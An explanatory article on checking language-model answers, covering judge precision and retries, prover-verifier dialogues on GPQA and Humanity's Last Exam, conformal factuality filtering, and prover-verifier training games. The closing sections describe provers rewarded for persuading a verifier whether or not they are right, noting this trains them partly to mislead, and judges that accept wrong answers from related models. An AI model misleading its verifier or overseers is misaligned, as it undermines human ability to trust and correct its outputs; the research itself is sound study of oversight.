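When p = 1% and t = 90%, the judge can accept only about one in every 11,000 wrong answers if 99% of the accepted answers are to be right. A sound checker has f = 0, so every answer it accepts is right whenever p is above zero.

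In Li and Hai's experiments, DeepSeek-V4-flash did well as a judge of optimisation models. It accepted about 64% of those with the right optimal value and 3.5% of the others. About a third of all the models were right, so roughly 90% of those it accepted were right. If only 1% of all the models had been right, with the same acceptance rates, only 16% of the accepted models would have been right.

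### Why retries do not help

A system could ask for new answers until the judge accepts one. Suppose each attempt is independent, with the same p, t and f. The chance that an attempt produces a right answer and the judge accepts it is p × t, and the chance of an accepted wrong answer is (1 − p) × f. The formula above still gives the probability that the accepted answer is right, whether the judge first accepts on attempt 1 or attempt 50. Retries increase the number of questions that get an answer, but with p = 10%, half of the accepted answers are still wrong.

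In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) state this as a limit, with accuracy approaching the judge's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are right, as the number of attempts grows. The limit equals the precision exactly only if accepted answers are equally reliable on every question. Suppose half of the questions are easier, with p = 19%, and half are harder, with p = 1%. After one attempt at each question, half of the accepted answers are right, as before. With unlimited retries, every question gets an accepted answer, and 68% of those to the easier questions are right but only 8% of those to the harder ones. Overall accuracy falls to 38%, because the system now also answers hard questions on which it would otherwise have abstained.

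### Tests of model judges

Lu and colleagues tested 37 language models on nine tasks. Judging helped least when a model judged its own answers and most when the judge came from a different family of models. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or closely related models. A judge may share the mistakes of the model it checks, so its verdict may add little. Judging helped most in mathematics and logic. Three of the nine tasks, Sudoku, matrix multiplication and the logic puzzle 3SAT, have fast exact checkers, so a practical system would not need a learned judge for them.

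*Trust but Verify* adds a dialogue between two models, a prover and a verifier. The prover gives an answer with three to five supporting claims, and the verifier challenges the weakest claim until it accepts or rejects the answer. The system reports an answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it during the dialogue. The table shows results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions from many fields.

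| Questions | Prover and verifier | Share reported | Right among reported | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
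| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The last column matters as much as the one before it. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the prover, nearly all the reported answers were right, but so were most of the withheld ones, so the high score came mainly from the prover. On Humanity's Last Exam, the weakest pair did worse than no selection, because the answers it reported were less accurate than those it withheld. *Trust but Verify* suggests that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate. Even the strongest pair reported wrong answers 41% of the time.

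The paper's measure of this collapse compares the accuracy of reported and withheld answers, so calculating it requires knowing which answers are right. Yet the paper describes the collapse as a warning sign that can be used without knowing the correct answers. A user with new questions would see only that the verifier had accepted 31% of the answers.

A simpler method did better in one comparison. Sonnet 4.6 answered each GPQA question eight times, and an answer was reported only if all eight agreed. This covered 72% of the questions, and 91.5% of the reported answers were right, but it took eight model calls per question instead of about three.

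### Limiting the rate of false claims

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a known error rate. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to factual text by removing doubtful claims. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect n questions of the kind that users will ask, and let the model answer them.
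2. Split each answer into separate claims and give each claim a confidence score, for example by counting how often it reappears when the model answers again.
3. Have people label each claim as true or false.
4. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim. Keeping only the claims above this score would leave nothing false.
5. Choose an error rate α and sort the n recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
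6. For a new question, keep only the claims that score above the threshold and merge them into a text.

Suppose nine questions give the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For α = 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.70. A new answer contains three claims about Marie Curie: that she won two Nobel Prizes (0.95), came from Warsaw (0.80) and died in 1936 (0.50). The system removes the last claim because its score is below 0.70. That claim is false, since she died in 1934.

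The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, which the system can't identify. If the new question comes from the same source as the other nine, this claim's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of being no higher than the eighth of the nine known scores, in which case the threshold removes every false claim. In general, the final text contains no false claim with probability at least 1 − α.

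The proof works for any language model and any scoring method, even random scores. A poor scoring method only makes the system remove more true claims. In this respect the guarantee resembles those in earlier sections, but it has several assumptions:

- The questions are *exchangeable*, which means that their order carries no information. A change of topic or of users can break this condition.
- The labels are correct.
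- An answer is true exactly when each of its claims is true, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out. "He took the medicine. He died an hour later" can mislead even if both sentences are true.
- Merging the remaining claims does not change them. Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 for this step.

They tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 questions from each of three collections. For short biographies, it raised the share of answers without false claims from about 25% to 80% and removed around half of the claims. For questions people had typed into a search engine, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. When they repeatedly split the questions in half, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other, the average share of true answers closely matched the target. Individual splits varied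 with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each half had only 25 questions.

The guarantee is statistical because it covers an average over many questions and over the choice of examples. At α = 20%, about 200 of 1,000 answers may contain a false claim, and these may be concentrated in certain kinds of questions. For example, the method could be right for 95% of questions about famous people and 50% of those about obscure people and still reach its overall target.

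An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as true. Chen and colleagues examined the method for systems that retrieve documents and found that strict targets often left answers empty or uninformative. The guarantee also failed when the new questions differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material. In their experiments, a language model supplied the true-or-false labels. They compared a sample of these labels with human judgments, but the proof covers agreement with the model's labels, not whether the claims are true.

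*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) changes how the system generates text, favouring complete answers whose claims score well together instead of deleting claims afterwards. The paper reports more useful answers than filtering produces at the same target, especially when claims depend on one another, but the guarantee is still statistical.

### Training a prover and a verifier against each other

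The interactive proofs in the previous section used questions that people had designed and proved sound. Two networks, a prover and a verifier, might instead learn such a method. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) reward the verifier for correct yes-or-no answers, and reward the prover whenever the verifier answers "yes", whether or not that is correct.

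In one prover-verifier task, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the position of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus, the prover sent the position that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. Once the networks find such a method, people may be able to understand it and prove it sound, which would be the best outcome for this research.

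Theory also supports the idea. Suppose some verifier in the permitted class is both sound and complete. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier commits to its strategy before it receives the problem, and the prover then chooses its best reply, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly the sound and complete methods. This result does not hold for other orders of play. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If both choose at the same time, the verifier may ignore the prover, and neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy.

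*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends this result to conversations with several rounds. In an experiment with small graphs, a verifier that could not solve the task alone learned to answer almost perfectly by questioning the prover. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini judged whether programs contained a bug, with GPT-4o as the prover. The best methods raised its accuracy by around 11% compared with a verifier trained alone. Part of this gain may reflect a weak baseline, because a different training scheme made the lone verifier much more accurate but had little effect on the average accuracy of the other methods.

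The theorems describe the stable outcome, and nobody has shown that a particular pair of large networks has reached it. Soundness requires the verifier to resist every possible prover on every input, but training exposes it to only one prover and a limited number of examples. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their method as a guarantee of safety. They add that it trains the prover partly to mislead, a skill that could also be used on people.

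The training also requires the right answer to every example. When the task is to write a good essay, nobody can supply an answer that all competent readers accept as right. For a claim about today's events, the prover's messages alone can't show whether the claim is true. If the museum is closed today, a dishonest prover can send exactly what an honest one would send on a day when it is open.
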